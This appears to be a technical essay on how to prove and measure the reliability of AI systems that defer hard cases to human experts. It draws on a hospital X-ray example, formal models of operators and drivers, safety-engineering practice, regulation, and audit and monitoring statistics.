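A hospital can still prove something about its final decisions when its radiologist may tire, fall behind or follow the machine's suggestions, but the proof has to include a model of the radiologist. In *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, Li, Sadigh and colleagues point out that when a pilot shares control with an autopilot, the system's correctness depends on the actions of both. A proof about such a system needs an explicit assumption about the person, which others can check or dispute.

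### A contract with the expert

Engineers often verify a large system one part at a time, by assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part gets a contract of the form "if the surroundings meet these conditions, the part will behave like this". For the hospital, the contract could be:

if the expert answers every deferred X-ray within T minutes and misreads at most a share p of them, then the system's error is at most q

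The machine misreads 28 of every 1,000 X-rays and defers 300, so q = 0.028 + 0.3p. If p is 10%, q is 5.8%, as before.

The word "every" makes this contract fragile. In the queueing example, 8.2% of answers took longer than an hour on an ordinary day. With T set to 60, the first condition is then false and the contract puts no limit on the system's error. A more useful version allows a share ℓ of the answers to be late and counts each of them as a failure:

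q = 0.028 + 0.3 · (p + ℓ)

To keep its promise of 6%, the hospital needs p + ℓ to be at most 10.7%. If the radiologist misreads 10% of the deferred X-rays, only two of the 300 can be late.

Overload breaks the condition on time. With 350 deferrals a day and capacity for only 320, the queue grows until almost every answer is late. Fatigue breaks the condition on error, since the tiring radiologist in the earlier example misread 14.5% of the X-rays on a day with 500 deferrals. Automation bias also breaks the condition on error, because the radiologist who saw the machine's suggestions misread 12.7%.

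A hospital that sees the radiologist's error rise can't tell from this contract whether fatigue or bias is responsible. It helps to give the router and the expert contracts of their own:

- Router: if at most 300 of the day's 1,000 X-rays are hard, it defers at most 300.
- Expert: if at most 300 X-rays arrive in a day and the screen shows no suggestions, at most 10.7% of the answers are wrong or late.
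- System: if the router and the expert both do this, and the machine misreads at most 28 of the X-rays it keeps, at most 6% of all X-rays end in failure.

On a day with 500 hard X-rays, the router's condition fails, and the hospital can find this out by counting deferrals, long before it knows which readings were wrong. If someone switches on a display of the machine's suggestions, the expert's second condition fails that same day. The contracts remain true, because "if A, then B" isn't refuted when A is false, but they no longer limit the number of misreadings.

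### Calculating with a model of the person

These contracts take the expert's error rate as given. To derive it from what happens during the day, researchers can model the expert as a Markov chain, a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of an event, or the expected value of a quantity, over all possible paths through the chain, whereas a simulation would only estimate these from a sample of paths.

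A very small chain for the hospital has two states, rested and tired. The radiologist starts the day rested and misreads 5% of the hard X-rays. After each X-ray, there is a probability a of becoming tired, which lasts for the rest of the day and raises the error to 15%. The chance of still being rested at the k-th X-ray is (1 − a)^(k−1), so

expected misreadings = sum over k from 1 to 300 of [ 0.15 − 0.10 · (1 − a)^(k−1) ]

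If a is 0.5%, the radiologist is expected to misread 29.4 of the 300 X-rays. Adding the machine's 28 errors gives a system risk of 5.7%, so the hospital has proved that it keeps its promise on average. If a is 1%, the expected number of misreadings rises to 35.5 and the system risk to 6.3%. The promise fails once a passes about 0.67%. The calculation is exact, but the result depends on a, which is hard to measure because nobody can see when a radiologist becomes tired.

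### An operator who flies a drone

In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) include a human operator's workload, skill and fatigue in a model of this kind. Their drone watches six places along a network of roads. It mostly flies itself, while the operator steers the camera and chooses the next road at three of the places.

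Each time the operator takes a picture, workload is low or high with equal probability. In the main example, the chance of a good picture is 90% under low workload and 80% under high workload, and a more skilled operator would have higher chances. A counter records the operator's camera tasks. After ten tasks, fatigue multiplies both chances by 0.7, to 63% and 56%. If the picture is bad, the drone circles and the operator tries again. Each circle takes 10 units of time, and flying between neighbouring points takes 60.

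Combining this with a model of the drone gives about 60,000 states. The PRISM model checker can find the flight plan with the shortest expected time, or the one with the fewest expected entries into restricted zones, where flying is dangerous. For a mission to three of the places, the fastest plan took about 400 units of time and entered restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones completely took at least 1,040 units.

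Fatigue appeared to affect these trade-offs less than skill did, perhaps because it adds little time in the model. A rested operator needs about 1.2 attempts to get a good picture and a tired one about 1.7, a difference of half a circle, or five units of time. The operator in the model also recognises every bad picture, so fatigue adds time but never leaves a mistake undetected. A tired radiologist who misses a fracture doesn't know it and won't ask for a second look. A model of deferral would therefore need a state for mistakes that nobody notices.

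Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators and say their experiments use "some fictional numbers" chosen to fit general trends in research on human performance. The calculations show that the method works but don't predict how any particular operator will perform. The operator's choice of roads, which shifted the results most, also followed invented probabilities.

A second version of the model depends less on such numbers. It treats the mission as a game in which the drone needs a plan that works even if the operator chooses the worst roads. This assumption is much weaker, but it raised the expected mission time to about 3,500 units when the operator made every choice at the three places. Feng and colleagues shortened that time by assuming that the operator sometimes leaves the choice to the drone, which requires measuring only how often this happens.

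They also describe a compromise between a fixed set of probabilities and a worst-case opponent. The designers specify a range of possible operator behaviour, and the plan's guarantee holds for every operator within that range. A wider range covers more people but usually supports a weaker guarantee. As a further extension, they propose proving statements of the form "assumption about the operator implies guarantee about the mission", the same form as the hospital's contract.

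Learning the person's behaviour from data also reduces the guesswork. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) does this for a simulated drone mission. Without help, the learned human strategy broke the mission's requirements with a probability of 0.496. The paper then repeats the synthesis with altered versions of the strategy, which tests how much the result depends on modelling the person correctly.

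### A car that monitors its driver

The SafeSCAD project applied similar methods to cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, describe a system that watches the driver and uses alerts, or a lower speed, to keep the driver ready. Each state in their model combines three things:

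- the driver's attention, which is attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive
- the alerts that are switched on
- the speed of the car

The alerts and the speed affect how quickly the driver's attention changes. This calculation includes such effects of the machine on the person, which the usual formula for system risk leaves out.

The model also needs a lot of data. It uses rates, meaning how often a change happens per unit of time. The controller's rates are easy to find. If it takes half a second to act, its rate is two per second. Calinescu and colleagues call the driver's rates "much more difficult to determine". Two alerts and two speeds give eight combinations, and there are six possible changes between the three levels of attention, so the model may need up to 48 rates for the driver. Calinescu and colleagues suggest estimating them from published studies, experiments and recordings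 of real journeys, but found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive.

The car can't observe attention directly either, so it relies on a neural network whose inputs are the driver's eye movements, heart rate and sweating. The network's accuracy was 96% in predicting whether a driver would respond to a takeover request, 93% for how long the response would take, and 83% for how well the driver would then steer. It was least accurate on steering, which is the closest of the three to expert error. Grese and Pasareanu explain in *Verification of the learned model* how a verifier can prove that small changes in the inputs won't turn a "fast" prediction into a "slow" one, but such a proof covers the prediction and not the driver's actual reaction.

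Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, built the network's mistakes into the proof. Their method has three steps:

1. They run the network on test data and check each prediction, for example by asking whether its confidence is at least 80% and whether small changes to the input would alter it. They then count how often the network is right when a prediction passes the checks and how often when it fails.
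2. They insert these frequencies into the model of the driver as transition probabilities. An inattentive driver whom the network mistakes for an attentive one becomes one of the things that can happen.
3. They search for rules about when to sound which alerts, and a model checker calculates the result of each rule.

The checks can separate good predictions from bad ones well. In another test, in which a robot had to avoid collisions, the network recognised one of its two classes 95% of the time when its prediction passed the confidence check and 50% of the time when the prediction failed the check.

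The car had three alerts, using light, sound and vibration, and the network had learned from people in a driving simulator. The aim was to prove that over a 45-minute trip, the expected total risk would be at most 100 and the expected total nuisance to the driver at most 6,000, on scales built into the model. When Calinescu and colleagues (2024) designed the rules as if the network were always right, none was predicted to meet both limits. The predictions also differed considerably from what the rules achieved once the model included the network's mistakes. When the model included those mistakes from the start, the search produced rules that met both limits. Adding the confidence check brought the trade-off between risk and nuisance much closer to what a perfect network would allow.

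The evaluation took place in simulation. Calinescu and colleagues (2024) also state that the guarantees hold only for the assumed operating conditions. If the test data don't represent real driving, the rules may exceed the limits. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method so that a system builds a new controller when its network changes, and with it the network's measured uncertainty. A change in the driver would still require new measurements of the driver.

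### How process engineers count on people

Chemical plants have long relied on people to respond to alarms, and their engineers have had to judge how much those responses reduce risk. In a layer of protection analysis, engineers give each safeguard a credit, which is the factor by which it reduces the frequency of an accident. An operator's response to an alarm has a credit of 10 if it fails one time in ten. If a tank would otherwise overflow once in ten years, that response reduces the expected frequency to once in a hundred years.

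One way to estimate that failure rate is human reliability analysis. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, starts with a basic error rate for the type of task and multiplies it for each condition that makes errors more likely:

error rate = basic rate × [ (M − 1) · s + 1 ] × …

M is the largest factor by which the condition could multiply errors, and s, between 0 and 1, is the analyst's judgement of how strongly the condition is present. Suppose an expert misreads 5% of hard X-rays without time pressure, and time pressure can multiply errors by up to 5. An analyst who sets s at 0.25 gets a factor of 2 and an error rate of 10%. Another who sets it at 0.5 gets a factor of 3 and an error rate of 15%, which is worse than the machine's 14%. The two analysts would give the hospital opposite advice about whether the machine should defer.

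The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* warns that such methods need expert application and are subject to user error. It doesn't specify how reliable an operator should be assumed to be. But if an alarm and the operator's response are supposed to reduce risk by a factor of more than 10, they count as a safety instrumented system, and an ordinary alarm isn't enough. These systems come under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety equipment, which allows an operator to be part of one.

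Practice varies below and above that threshold. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* reports that some engineers give an operator's response no credit, while others give it more than 10. In *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, Stack and Delanoy report that safety teams often find it hard to judge whether they are claiming the right amount, and present a tool that Dow Chemical developed to make these judgements more consistent. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) considers a plant that claims 10 for its ordinary control system and another 10 for an alarm with separate sensors in the same system. It suggests that the combined 100 might be the most anyone should claim, partly because the alarm layer includes a human.

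Engineers can't claim the credit just because an operator is present. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* lists four conditions:

- The operator is not the person who caused the problem.
- The operator can finish the response before the accident would happen.
- The alarm is clear, the steps are in writing and the operator has training.
- There is evidence that the operator can reliably notice the problem and act in time.

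These conditions resemble the expert's contract in the hospital, since both set a time limit and require evidence about error. The failure rate also includes late and missing responses, as p + ℓ does. If the hospital adopted the threshold of 10 as a ceiling, it would always assume that at least 10% of deferred X-rays go wrong. Even if a radiologist failed on only 1% of them in a trial, the hospital would assume a failure rate of 10% and claim a system risk of 5.8% instead of 3.1%.

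This rule of thumb protects against optimism, but people can still fail more often than it assumes. The radiologist who saw the machine's suggestions failed on 12.7% of the deferred X-rays, so a hospital that assumed 10% would still have overstated the system's reliability. The listed conditions would not necessarily reveal this, because they concern whether the operator caused the problem, not whether the machine influenced the operator's judgement.

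### When nobody answers

Rules for automated driving instead require the car to cope if the driver does nothing. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed while the driver does something else. According to Calinescu and colleagues (2021), the original 2020 version allowed this at up to 60 km/h. When the car approaches a situation it can't handle, it must issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, early enough for an attentive driver to do so safely. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping.

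With a fallback like this, a proof no longer has to assume that the person answers in time. The designers can try to prove that

for every input in S, the expert answers within T minutes or the machine carries out the fallback

This claim is only about the car and its timer, so overload or a sleeping driver can't make it false. But the fallback protects only against a driver who doesn't respond. If a startled driver takes the wheel and swerves into the next lane, that counts as a response and the fallback isn't triggered. The condition on the expert's error is therefore still needed, which may be why the regulation also requires the car to check whether the driver is available, for instance by detecting blinking or head movements.

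The fallback also has risks. Calinescu and colleagues (2021) note that it can mean stopping in a motorway lane, and recommend it only as a last resort. Many fallbacks at once can cause problems that a single one would not, as happened when robotaxis stopped during San Francisco's power cut.

For deferral, a good fallback is an action that the machine can take without help and that does little harm even if unnecessary. Only some tasks have one.

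| Deferred case | Possible fallback if nobody answers | Cost of the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent asks to delete files | Leave the files alone | The work stops |
| A payment looks fraudulent | Hold the money | An honest customer waits |
| A wrist X-ray is hard to read | Put the wrist in a splint and recall the patient | Some patients wear a splint for nothing |
| Two aircraft are on course to collide | Follow the machine's own advice | The machine may be wrong |

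In the hospital, about 25 of the 300 deferred X-rays take longer than an hour. If half of them show a fracture, a splint would be the right provisional treatment for about 12 patients and unnecessary for the other 12 or so. That is much better than counting all 25 as failures, although the hospital would need staff to apply the splints. The aircraft have no equivalent provisional action, so if the pilot doesn't answer, the system has to use the same judgement it had rated too unreliable to act on.

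### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, especially when a system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

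Article 14 doesn't set a maximum error rate for the person, so complying with it would not establish the value of p in the hospital's contract. Awareness may not reduce p much, since faulty advice misled even the physicians in Pakistan whose training had covered how to evaluate AI output.

### Are models of people too crude?

A critic could object that nobody understands fatigue or attention well enough to put them into a proof. Feng and colleagues invented the numbers for their operator, and the SafeSCAD model may need 48 rates for which there is little data. In the hospital's two-state chain, raising one probability from 0.5% to 0.7% is enough to break the promise. A proof with such inputs could be worse than none, because it makes a guess look like a mathematical result.

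More detailed models don't remove the difficulty. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes models in which the operator's true state is hidden and has to be inferred from behaviour, including some that track how long each state lasts. These models reflect more realistically what an observer can know, but they also have more parameters to estimate.

The usual reply is that leaving the human out is also a modelling choice, because it assumes the human is perfect. A hospital that counts only the machine's mistakes assumes the radiologist makes none. The radiologist's real error rate is 10%, so any guess above zero and below 20% would be more accurate.

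This reply is effective against guarantees about the final decision, such as those that assume an auditor who corrects every error, but not against a verified deferral, which guarantees nothing about that decision.

The critic is right that a single invented number can't support a precise promise, but a range can support a more modest one. Suppose the hospital can't show that its radiologist fails on 10% of the deferred X-rays, but has good reason to believe that the failure rate, including late answers, is never above 13%. System risk is then at most 0.028 + 0.3 × 0.13 = 6.7%. The hospital can't promise 6%, but it can prove that the system fails less often with deferral than the machine does alone, which is 7% of the time. If the hospital assumes nothing about the radiologist, it has to allow for one who gets every deferred X-ray wrong, and the best limit it can prove is 32.8%.

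## Measuring the expert under deferral

To claim that its radiologist fails on at most 13% of deferred X-rays, the hospital needs evidence of the radiologist's error rate on the X-rays that the router defers, at the normal workload and with the normal display. The hospital's records are unlikely to contain this figure.

### What the records leave out

Before the machine arrived, the radiologist labeled every X-ray, easy or hard, but afterwards labeled only those the router sent. Leitão and colleagues describe the same gap in fraud detection, where analysts review the purchases on which the model is least confident. The records have no human answers for the other purchases, and a company can't safely extrapolate those answers from the deferred purchases, because the two groups differ. The analysts also change as they learn.

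Often the correct answer is missing too. A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, a problem known as selective labels. In the hospital, the radiologist's 30 daily misreadings are 18 missed fractures and 12 false alarms. Suppose half of the patients with a missed fracture return in pain within a month, and nobody ever discovers the false alarms, because a wrist that was never broken looks healed when the splint comes off. After a month, the hospital knows of only 9 of the 30 mistakes and records an error rate of 3% instead of 10%. Breast-screening trials count the cancers that appear between screenings, but that means waiting until the next screening is due.

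Leitão and colleagues mention a partial remedy that uses the fraud discovered among purchases that analysts approve. If two analysts review similar purchases and decline the same share, the one who approves less fraud is better. This comparison ranks the analysts but doesn't give their error rates.

The records also stop once the router stops deferring, so the system can't detect that a tired expert has recovered.

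### Second readings and seeded cases

The hospital can audit a random sample of deferred X-rays. A second radiologist reads each one without seeing the first radiologist's answer, because they might otherwise follow it. The first radiologist doesn't know which X-rays are in the sample.

Agreement between two readers doesn't prove they are right. Suppose each misreads 10% of the X-rays, and half of each reader's mistakes are on X-rays that the other also misreads. They disagree on 10% of the X-rays. If the hospital assumes their mistakes are unrelated, it will estimate from this disagreement that each reader has an error rate of 5.3%, about half the true figure. It therefore needs a more reliable check, such as a CT scan, for some of the X-rays they agree on as well as those they don't.

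To avoid waiting for the truth, the hospital can seed the queue with old X-rays whose answers are known and count how many the radiologist gets wrong. Companies that pay online workers to label data routinely do this with "gold" questions, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). But the seeded X-rays have to resemble the ones that the router defers. A hospital is most likely to know the answer for patients who had further scans, and their X-rays may be unusually difficult or show unusually serious injuries.

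### How many audits are enough

If the expert's error rate is p and the audited cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n audits is (1 − p)^n. For p = 5% and n = 59, it is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So if 59 audits contain no error, the hospital can reject an error rate of 5% or more at the 95% confidence level. With 58 audits, the chance would be 5.1%, just above the 5% cutoff.

The hospital's radiologist, who misreads 10% of X-rays, has only a 0.2% chance of passing this test by reading 59 in a row correctly. A more realistic aim is to show that the error rate is below some higher limit. Suppose that exactly 10% of the audited readings are wrong and no answers are late.

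| What the hospital wants to show | Radiologist's error must be below | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral beats the machine alone | 14% | about 220 |
| The 13% limit holds | 13% | about 360 |
| System risk is within the promised 6% | 10.7% | more than 5,000 |

About half of all samples will contain more errors than that by chance, so the hospital should plan for larger numbers. Showing that deferral helps takes fairly few audits, but showing that the hospital keeps its promise takes over 5,000, because the promised risk is only slightly above the calculated risk.

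### When accuracy lasts half a day

These sample sizes assume that every audit measures the same error rate. Suppose instead that the radiologist's accuracy is stable only for half a day, and that the hospital audits one X-ray in each of 59 half-days and finds no errors. The hospital can still reject an average error rate of 5% or more over the whole period, but it has only one correct reading for any given afternoon. A radiologist who misread 90% of X-rays one afternoon would have a one in ten chance of passing that afternoon's audit.

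To reject a 5% error rate for each half-day separately, the hospital would need 59 error-free audits per half-day, or 118 a day out of 300 deferred X-rays. Each result would still describe a half-day that had already ended.

The hospital can pool audits from periods it has reason to think are alike, such as all mornings. The crowdsourcing paper cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Applied to a year of 75,000 deferred X-rays, the rule gives 274 seeded cases, or about one a day, but applied to each day separately, it gives 17 a day. The right number depends on how long the radiologist's accuracy stays the same, which the rule doesn't account for.

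Accuracy is sometimes very stable. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed online workers for as long as they worked on a set of tasks. Those who did at least 100 question-answering tasks started with an average accuracy of 88.4% and ended at 87.5%, and the typical worker's accuracy changed by about 3 percentage points. Pooling seems reasonable for workers like these, although a worker whose accuracy is the same at the start and end can still have temporary drops in between.

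*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) monitors machine-learning models by their average error over a moving window of the last N cases. It requests correct answers for a few of those cases and triggers a safe fallback if the upper bound on the error is too high. With ten audits a day, the hospital would need a window of 36 working days to collect 360 audits. A shorter window would reflect changes in the radiologist's performance sooner but give a much less precise estimate.

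### Alarms

The hospital also wants to know promptly if the radiologist gets worse. If it ran an ordinary statistical test every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over 52 independent weeks would be 93%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this with bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. They raise an alarm when

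L_t > U + ε

where U is an upper bound on the original error rate, L_t is a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began, and ε is the increase that the user is willing to tolerate. If the error never rises by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a level chosen in advance, however often the user checks. The correct answers may arrive late or in batches. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed the test for machine-learning models, but it needs only a record of right and wrong answers, so a hospital could apply it to audits of a radiologist.

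Because L_t concerns the average since the start, a long good record can hide a recent decline. Suppose the radiologist misreads 10% of the first 1,000 audited X-rays and 20% from then on. The average doesn't pass 13% until about 430 audits later, and the alarm would take longer still. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. This gives a weaker guarantee, which limits how soon a false alarm comes on average but not the chance of ever having one.

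Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, uses a simple formula for tests of this kind, based on betting. After each audit,

new evidence = max(1, old evidence) × [1 + λ · (L − τ)]

where L is 1 for a wrong reading and 0 for a right one, τ is the highest acceptable error rate, and λ is the size of the bet. With τ at 13% and a bet suited to detecting an error rate of 20%, λ is about 0.62. Each wrong reading then multiplies the evidence by 1.54 and each right one by 0.92. If the hospital raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 1,000, and the error rate never exceeds 13%, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 audits.

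If the error rate rises to 20%, the alarm takes about 360 audits to go off, or 36 working days at ten a day. With a bet suited to a jump to 40%, it would take only about 30 audits to detect one. Alarms are therefore useful against large failures, but too slow to detect the fatigue of a radiologist who gets tired every afternoon and recovers overnight.

One way to save on audits is to monitor the X-rays, which is free, and audit more cases when they look unusual. Cao proves that this can speed up detection if the harmful change also affects the inputs. But a radiologist's fatigue doesn't change the X-rays, so monitoring them wouldn't reveal it. In one of Cao's tests, a model's error rate rose while its inputs stayed the same, and the budget allowed audits of 0.2% of cases. A method that monitored the inputs failed to raise an alarm within 200,000 cases in all 500 runs, while one that reacted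 to earlier audit results failed in 2. After some harmless changes in the inputs, the first method requested audits of almost every case. In a hospital, that could happen when a technician changes the scanner's settings.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas, and Cao describes it as monitoring with synthetic labels. Using synthetic labels could reduce the number of audits, but the labels would come from a model, and models are least reliable on the X-rays that are deferred.

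### Deferring some cases at random

To detect a recovery, the router has to continue sending the expert some cases that it would otherwise keep, as Mou and colleagues suggest. If it picks these cases at random, they are representative of the kept cases.

Suppose the hospital stops deferring its 150 hard wrist X-rays a day because the radiologist's error on them has risen to 20%, against the machine's 14%. It still sends the radiologist 5% of them at random, or 7.5 a day, and checks every answer. While the radiologist's error stays at 20%, this adds about one misreading every two days. When the error falls back to 10%, the hospital needs about 220 checked readings to show that the error is below 14%. Collecting them takes 29 working days, during which the machine makes about 170 more mistakes than the radiologist would have made. Sending 20% of the X-rays at random would reduce the delay to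 a little over seven days and the extra mistakes to about 35, but it would add almost two misreadings a day before the radiologist improves.

The random sample also doesn't measure how the radiologist performs under a full workload. A radiologist who reads eight wrists a day may do well because there are only eight. If workload caused the original decline, the error may return as soon as the router sends all 150 again. The hospital would do better to raise the number in stages and measure the error at each stage.

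Random deferral takes up capacity as well. If the hospital also sends 2% of its 700 easy X-rays to the radiologist, 14 more arrive each day. In the queueing model, with 314 arrivals and room for 320, the mean time to a decision rises from 24 minutes to 80. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the feedback has to wait in the same queue, so extra deferrals also delay the information they are meant to provide. Lykouris and Weng warn that reserving a fixed share of reviewers for this work can't adapt to changes in the number of cases and can waste reviewers' time.

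A hospital could limit the random exploration in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* to deferral, so that no patient gets a random diagnosis. The paper's regret bound wouldn't apply to this version without modification.

### Did deferring help?

Knowing the expert's error rate is only half of the comparison, because the hospital also wants to know what would have happened without deferral. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat this as a question about cause and effect. Each case has two potential outcomes. T(1) is 1 if the expert would answer correctly and 0 if not, and T(0) is the same for the machine. The effect of deferring the case is

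T(1) − T(0)

which is 1 if deferral corrects a mistake, −1 if it causes one, and 0 if it makes no difference. Normally we see only one of the two outcomes, as when a patient takes a drug and nobody can observe the same patient without it.

The hospital can still run the machine on a deferred X-ray and store its answer without showing it to anyone. If it also knows the correct answer, it can calculate the effect of deferring each of these X-rays. The average effect is the expert's accuracy on them minus the machine's, or 90% − 86% = 4 percentage points. The gain for the whole system is only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points, because the hospital defers 30% of its X-rays. Palomba and colleagues point out that the usual evaluations report this system-wide gain, which understates the effect on the deferred cases.

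The study tested seven deferral systems on one synthetic and four real datasets. With the most accurate system for each dataset, and the machine keeping 90% of cases (90% coverage), deferral raised accuracy on the deferred cases by 26.5 percentage points for everyday photographs and 29.5 for abusive tweets. For chest X-rays, the gain was largest at 80% coverage, at 20.9 points. For galaxy images, deferral reduced accuracy at coverages below 70% and had no statistically significant effect at 80% or 90%.

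The effect of deferral can differ between patients in ways an average doesn't show. At 80% coverage, deferring chest X-rays raised accuracy by 26.2 points for men, while the effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helped male patients but not female ones. The evidence for this is weak, since the test set had only about 880 X-rays and the system deferred about a fifth of them.

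The human answers in these tests came from existing annotations. For the galaxies, tweets and chest X-rays, each answer came from an annotator picked at random. None of the annotators were handling deferred cases, so the results describe how experts performed when labeling these datasets. The method would work equally well on records from a hospital where an AI system already defers cases to people.

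### Comparing cases at the threshold

Sometimes the machine's answers to deferred cases are unavailable, perhaps because the system's owner won't share them with an auditor. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases on either side of a cutoff. Most routers give each case a score and defer it if the score reaches a threshold. Two X-rays with scores just above and just below the threshold are almost alike, but the expert reads one and the machine the other. So

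effect at the threshold = expert's accuracy just above it − machine's accuracy just below it

This works if neither the expert's nor the machine's expected accuracy jumps at the threshold. Nobody can verify that directly, but an auditor can look for evidence against it, such as a jump in the number of cases at the threshold or apparent effects at false thresholds, where the decision-maker doesn't change. The galaxy data failed both checks because most of the scores were bunched around a single value. Palomba and colleagues also warn that the assumption could fail if experts make a special effort on deferred cases.

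A negative estimate means that the router defers too much, and a positive one means that it defers too little. On the synthetic data, the estimate was −35.6 points at 20% coverage and +48.5 points at 60%, and it was not statistically significant at 40% or 50%. This change of sign is expected, because the system was most accurate between 40% and 50% coverage. On the real data, most estimates were not statistically significant, partly because few cases lie close to the threshold. One exception was a system for detecting abusive tweets at 90% coverage, where the expert was 34.8 points more accurate than the machine at the threshold.

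The estimate gives no information about the hardest cases, which lie far above the threshold. Suppose the hospital has chosen its threshold well, so that the radiologist and the machine are equally accurate at the threshold and the estimate is zero. If the machine would misread 30% of the 50 hardest X-rays, the radiologist might misread 10% of them or 50%, and the estimate would be zero in both cases. The inputs in a verified deferral may also lie far above the threshold, and then this method can't show whether deferring them helps.

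If similar experts have worked with the same machine at different thresholds, an auditor can estimate the effect between those thresholds, under further assumptions, but not beyond the highest one. Random assignment would cover the hardest cases too, but Palomba and colleagues reject it as impractical or unethical in deferral systems. Their objection is persuasive when random assignment would keep a hard X-ray from the radiologist, but much less so when it would give an easy one an extra human reading. For hard cases, an auditor can get the same information without putting any patient at risk by storing the machine's answers and auditing the expert's.

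Both methods assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. Fatigue, queues and changes in the mix of cases break this assumption. The hospital can still compare the radiologist's actual answers with the machine's at the current workload, but it can't assume that the 4-point advantage would remain if it deferred twice as many cases.

### What measurement costs

Second readings take time from the same radiologists who read the deferred X-rays. Leitão and colleagues note that if each of n analysts reviewed every deferred case, the team's capacity would fall by a factor of n. Even modest audits can cause long delays when there is little spare capacity. Ten second readings a day would double the hospital's mean time to a decision, from 24 minutes to 48, and twenty would use up all the spare capacity. The hospital may be tempted to skip audits on busy days, which would make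 the measured error too low because the radiologist is most likely to make mistakes then.

Seeded cases also take up experts' time. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), hidden test questions made up at least a fifth of each annotator's judgements. If a fifth of the hospital's 320 daily readings were tests, the radiologists would have time for only 256 patients, and the backlog would grow by 44 a day.

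Seeded cases can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. The crowdsourcing paper notes that workers come to recognise gold questions when the pool is small. A radiologist who recognises a seeded X-ray may read it more carefully than the others. Seeding too many fractures would also make them more common in the queue, which could shift the radiologist's threshold for reporting one.

The results can also affect individual annotators. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a system that bases annotators' pay on their answers to test questions. In the study of arguments, annotators who failed more than a set share of the test questions, such as 20%, were removed from the task. When there are few questions, such a rule removes some good annotators by chance. With 20 questions and a 20% limit, an annotator with a true error rate of 10%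 has a 4% chance of being removed.

Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of an expert's accuracy over time to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using the records only for the deferral decision. A guarantee about the whole hospital requires only the team's average error, so the auditors can leave out the names. But a router that chooses between radiologists requires a record of each one's accuracy. Those records are also easy to misread, because if the router sends the hardest X-rays to the best radiologist, that radiologist may have the highest error rate in the department.
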